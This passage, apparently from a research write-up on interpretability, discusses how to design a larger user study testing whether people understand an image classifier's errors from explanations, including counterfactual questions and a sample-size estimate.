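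Their participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with accurate predictions only when the explanations were fully correct, so researchers cannot rely on people to notice when they have been misled. Some participants also predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A study of filter labels should therefore ask for more than a prediction. Participants could guess which of the highest-scoring classes the network wrongly chose, then say what would happen if someone lightened the shadow or painted out the fence. Researchers can check both answers by running the network.

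The study would also have to be larger than the one on zebras. If people's scores varied as much as they did there, an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point improvement on errors would require about 70 people per group, or 280 in all. It would need many more than 11 misclassified photographs too, because one unusual photograph in 11 can change a group's average by up to 9 points.
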